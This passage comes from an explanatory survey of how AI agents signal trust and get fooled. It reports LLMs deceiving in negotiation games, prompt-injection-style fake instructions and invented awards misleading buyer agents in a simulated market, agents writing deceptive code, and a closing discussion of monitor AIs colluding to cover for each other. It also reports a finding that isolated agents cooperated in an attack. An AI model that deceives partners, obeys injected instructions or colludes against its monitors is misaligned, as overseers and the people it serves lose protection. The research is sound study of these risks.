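|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, one word (Madmoun and Lahlou) | No | Talk helped everyone | Llama 3.3, GPT-4o |
| Stag hunt with a liar (El Mir and colleagues) | No | The liar and its partners both lost | Llama 3.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
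| Common pot with a factor of 1.6 (Madmoun and Lahlou) | Yes | Talk lowered the average | Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma (Lorè and colleagues) | Yes | Talk raised the average | Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Conquest (O'Neill and colleagues) | Yes | Deception helped the deceiver win | GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Among Us (Milkowski and Weninger) | Yes | Deception had no reliable link to winning | Llama 3.2 |

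Messages helped most reliably when no agent could gain by lying. When some could, the results were mixed, and none of the experiments compared what cooperators and exploiters each earned with and without messages. Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment with people allowed that comparison. Researchers could run the same test with AI agents by instructing some to exploit others, then improving signaling for all of them.

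Lying helped most clearly in the conquest game, which also had the most capable models. Llama 3.2, the model in Among Us, is far behind them, so its results do not show that language models in general are poor liars. But the two games also differ, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from better models and how much from a game in which lies are more useful.

Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative. In the conquest game, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the whole pool of models. It also kept more of its agreements, 78% compared with 70%, and won about twice as often. A partner that judged it only by whether it kept its deals would have rated it more trustworthy than the average player, even though it deceived more often.

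A newer model is not always harder to fool, though. In El Mir and colleagues' four-player groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped trusting for good after the first betrayal in all 17 trials, and so did GPT-4o in nearly identical tests. In groups of six, Claude did so in only 8 of 14 trials and GPT-4o in 5 of 16. Qwen never stopped trusting for good in the tests that varied group size, but it did in 7 of 15 trials when its partners included GPT-4o and Claude. How well an agent protects itself therefore depends on the other agents in its group as well as on the model, and a test with one set of partners may not predict its behavior with another.

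## AI in use: signals that became cheap and signals that can be checked

In experiments, researchers decide how much money or effort it takes to send a message and whether anyone can check it. In markets, AI has already changed how much it takes to send one, and the clearest evidence comes from online hiring.

### Proposals that anyone can tailor

On Freelancer, a large online marketplace, employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert use the platform's records to test whether employers relied on the effort workers put into their proposals, and what happened once language models could write them. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

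The researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one was tailored to the job. Workers who pasted nearly the same text into several applications got no credit for tailoring. They also measured how long workers took to apply after opening a job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
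|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 overall, 11.9 with the platform's AI writing tool |
| Price difference that offsets a one-standard-deviation better score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Workers who spent more time on a proposal | Scored higher | Scored higher without the tool, lower with it |
| Higher score predicted a completed job with a five-star rating | Yes | No |

Proposal scores varied more than before, but higher scores no longer predicted who would do the job well. Time spent on an application still predicted success, but employers cannot see it. Employers kept paying something for a high score after it had stopped predicting success, so they may have adjusted too little. However, the later sample includes only 1,659 hired workers, which may be too few to detect a weak link between scores and success.

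Galdin and Silbert built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market to estimate who loses when the signal fails. As in Spence's theory, abler workers find it easier to put in effort. They simulated the same market without written signals. The ablest fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

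These effects were simulated, not observed in actual hiring, but they fit cheap-talk theory, in which honest senders lose out once listeners ignore a signal. In the model, ratings and other visible characteristics did little to replace the lost signal because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

Evidence from the introduction of the platform's writing tool is less bleak. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared changes in outcomes between workers who gained access to the tool and those who did not. Access made letters more tailored and raised the chance of a callback, and the weakest writers' letters improved most. But letters became less informative overall, and employers gave more weight to a worker's past jobs on the platform. The study found no evidence that overall matching or wages changed over six months. The simulation removes the written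 signal completely, whereas employers on the platform had only begun to discount it, which could explain much of the difference in results.

The callback result applies to workers who have the tool while many of their rivals lack it. Part of their gain comes from employers who still read a tailored letter as a sign of effort, so we can't use the result to predict what happens once everyone has the tool.

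In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI again improved weaker applicants' letters most, but did not win them more interviews, because the gains were in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. This helps honest writers only as long as recruiters can identify their letters.

### False credentials in agent markets

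When an AI agent does the buying, a language model evaluates the seller's claims instead of a person. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. In one set of tests, a business added false claims to its description: invented awards and certificates, invented reviews and customer numbers, or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other descriptions contained text posing as system instructions that told the customer's agent what to choose.

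The outcome depended heavily on the model. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 was nearly as resistant. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid a business more often when it claimed false awards or popularity. These two models and GPT-4o often sent all their payments to the business that used fake instructions.

The tests included no honest business with real awards, so they can't show whether better models resist false awards by judging signals better or by ignoring all awards. An agent that ignores every award can't be fooled by a false one, but it also takes away the real winner's advantage. The experiment therefore shows which buyers a liar can fool, but provides little evidence on whether honest sellers gain when buyers improve.

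Many agents also barely compared their options. They chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did so every time in some conditions. With such buyers, replying quickly helps a seller more than being trustworthy or seeming so. Bansal and colleagues also used a static market, so sellers could not try new lies and buyers could not learn from bad purchases.

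### Identity, code and deposits

A buyer can rely less on its own judgment if a claim comes with evidence the buyer can check. Several companies have published standards for how agents communicate, including Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol. Bansal and colleagues describe a protocol for payments, Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop. It uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for purchases that agents make. Such a signature can help a shop confirm that a customer authorized a payment, but it isn't evidence that the shop will deliver.

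Most checks have a gap of this kind, because they establish something other than the intention to cooperate.

| Mechanism | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Can an exploiter pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity credential | Who vouches for the sender | How the sender will behave | Yes, if the issuer accepts it |
| Signed record of past deals | Past acts | The next act | Yes, by behaving well until the stakes are high |
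| Attested hardware | Which code is running | What that code will do | Yes, if the listener misjudges the code |
| Trusted mediator | That it will carry out agreed moves | Anything it does not control | It can join, but cannot defect on those moves |
| Staked deposit | That betrayal has a price | Betrayals worth more than the deposit | Yes, if the gain is large enough |
| Disclosed source code | The rule the code follows | Whether the agent really runs that code | Yes, if the reader misses the trick |

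The sender of a message signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the digital signature with the matching public key. An issuer, such as a company registry, can sign a statement that links the public key to a known business. A digital signature is close to an index because producing it requires the private key, but a thief who steals the key can produce it too.

Identities help cooperators mainly by letting agents avoid those who have betrayed others, so a new identity must not be free, or exploiters could simply replace theirs. Suppose a new identity costs 5 and news of a betrayal spreads before the next deal. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, a betrayal earns 4, so an exploiter loses 1 on each identity it uses up. A cooperator gains 2 from each trusting partner and recovers the fee after three deals. But if an exploiter can betray ten partners before the news spreads, an identity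 must cost more than 40 to deter it.

Attested hardware can show what code an agent is running. A secure chip computes a fingerprint of the program it loads and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A listener that trusts the manufacturer can compare the fingerprint with that of a program it has already examined. For an agent based on a language model, the fingerprint would have to cover the instructions and tools as well as the model. In the conquest game, one added instruction made a player far more deceptive without any change to the model. Even with a complete fingerprint, a listener learns little about the agent's intent if nobody can predict what the model will do.

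A mediator can make intent almost irrelevant. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma may let a mediator choose their move. If both do, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. An exploiter whose partner uses the mediator gets at most 1 by staying out and 3 by joining, so it joins. Whatever the other player does, a player who joins never does worse than one who stays out and defects. This is a conditional commitment of the kind Dafoe and colleagues recommend, and it doesn't require identifying anyone as a cooperator. It works only if the mediator controls the moves. A mediator that holds both sides' money can make a simultaneous exchange safe, but it cannot force a contractor to do careful work next month.

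Deposits can cover later behavior, but someone has to judge it. Suppose an arbiter has probability c of keeping the deposit of an agent that betrays its partner, and probability e of wrongly keeping a cooperator's. An exploiter gains 4 from being trusted, so the deposit has to be more than 4/c to deter it. A cooperator gains 2 and loses an average of 4e/c, so posting the deposit is worthwhile only if e is less than half of c. With c = 0.8 and e = 0.1, a deposit of just over 5 deters exploiters and takes about 0.5 from each cooperator on average. But if the same deposit backs ten deals at once, an exploiter can betray all ten partners for a gain of 40.

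*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tests a related mechanism with AI agents. In one version of its simulated market, buyers can only rate sellers, while in another they can also challenge the warrants attached to a sale. Comparing the two can show whether the right to challenge a false claim restrains sellers that have learned to manage their ratings.

### Two programs that read each other

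Disclosing code comes closest to revealing intent, because a simple program's code is its intention. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before it moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by replacing their own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits Howard and McAfee with describing a suitable program in the 1980s, which it calls CliqueBot. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

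Two CliqueBots get 3 each in a one-shot game with no outside enforcement. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. This resembles the secret handshake, except that mimicry fails, because an exploiter that copies the whole program will also cooperate with its copies.

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that it would defect against a version of itself that differed only by an added comment. Agents from different companies would almost never have identical code, so they would almost never cooperate under this rule.

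Barasz and colleagues analyze FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots play each other, the outcome is harder to see, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

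A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles it. The theorem applies to a formal system that can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true". Such a system can also prove P itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does:

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true.
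3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. The system can prove this just from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The argument works even if the two FairBots use different programming languages. A version of it also works for programs that search only for proofs up to some length, as any real program must, if the limit is high enough.

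FairBot still cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The next table shows what the program in each row earns, using the same payoffs as before.

| | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
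|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

When programs can read each other's code, "always defect" can exploit only the unconditional cooperator. But reading code also helps PrudentBot identify that cooperator and earn 5 by defecting against it, and PrudentBot never earns less than FairBot. Transparency therefore favors agents that cooperate conditionally, but it doesn't protect agents that trust everyone, and it helps more sophisticated agents identify them.

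It can also lock in unequal deals. Suppose one program always cooperates with a second program, which cooperates in return only half the time, and each defects against any other program. The first program's average payoff is 1.5 and the second's is 4. This is also a program equilibrium, because a player who switched to another program would get at most 1. Which deal the players reach depends on bargaining before anyone submits a program.

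A program can also check another program by simulating it instead of proving what it will do. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it, then copies that move. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If this probability is 5%, two such programs always cooperate, after an average of 19 nested simulations. Against a constant defector, the program averages 0.95 instead of 1, and the defector averages 1.2, far below the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

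### How much agents need to see

Companies are unlikely to publish the full code of their agents. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when programs have only partial information. They took eight simple programs, including a version of FairBot with limited proofs, and simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

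With full transparency, every simulated population ended up cooperating completely, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Most of these populations kept some unconditional cooperators, but in every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player used the limited FairBot at least one ninth of the time. The unconditional cooperators seem to depend on there being enough limited FairBots that exploitation brings no gain.

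Under partial transparency, a program gets a signal that narrows down which program it faces. It cooperates if the probability that the other program is one it would cooperate with is high enough. When the required probability was 80%, cooperation failed if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program's identity, and became universal at 48%. When the required probability was only 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough. When it was 100%, cooperation required full transparency.

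So agents may not need to reveal everything, especially where betrayal does little damage and they can be less cautious. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs are. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues add that such programs still differ greatly from neural networks, because nobody can prove in this way how a network will behave from its weights.

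Language models could help close the gap by writing and reading short programs that act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

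If the errors were equally common for both kinds of program, 84% accuracy would mean that h is 0.84 and m is 0.16. In the earlier example with a quarter cooperators, trusting such a reader would be worthwhile as long as the listener lost less than about 3.5 from a betrayal. Trusting it would not be safe enough for access to a bank account, where the loss was 10. These programs were also not written to fool a reader, as an exploiter's would be.

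In the second experiment, some agents did try. Copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code, and revised them over ten stages after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some copies were told to maximize their payoff without deceiving anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and others only to maximize their payoff. The programs played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one used here, for ten rounds per stage.

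The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead. They gained moderately from the cooperative agents but did not substantially outperform their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly responded with defenses. After the first stage, programs read each other's code much less and relied more on each other's past play. Heller and Mohlin's model predicts a similar shift from signals to records.

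Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, so the result depends on which is common at the start. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take the other player's coins, plain payoff maximizers displaced both. The results show that transparency does not guarantee cooperation when agents write the programs themselves, but they do not show how much worse cooperators would have done without it, because agents could read each other's code in every game.

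### When cooperation harms outsiders

Duclaux and colleagues treat the cooperation in their simulations as a warning. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to check or challenge another. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would be better off if neither did, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means covering for each other. Signals that make the two systems trust each other then harm the people who depend on the check, just as an agreement between two firms to raise prices harms their customers.

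The danger also exists outside simulations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, which found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated and cooperated in an attack on a third party.

Signed identities and readable code help two strangers' agents complete an honest trade, but they would equally help two agents keep a secret from their overseers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat transparency between agents as something for designers to control. A marketplace operator might want trading partners to learn a good deal about each other, while a company that uses one agent to monitor another might want to limit what each can find out. Limiting this is difficult if the agents run on the same model, because each can already predict much of the other's behavior.
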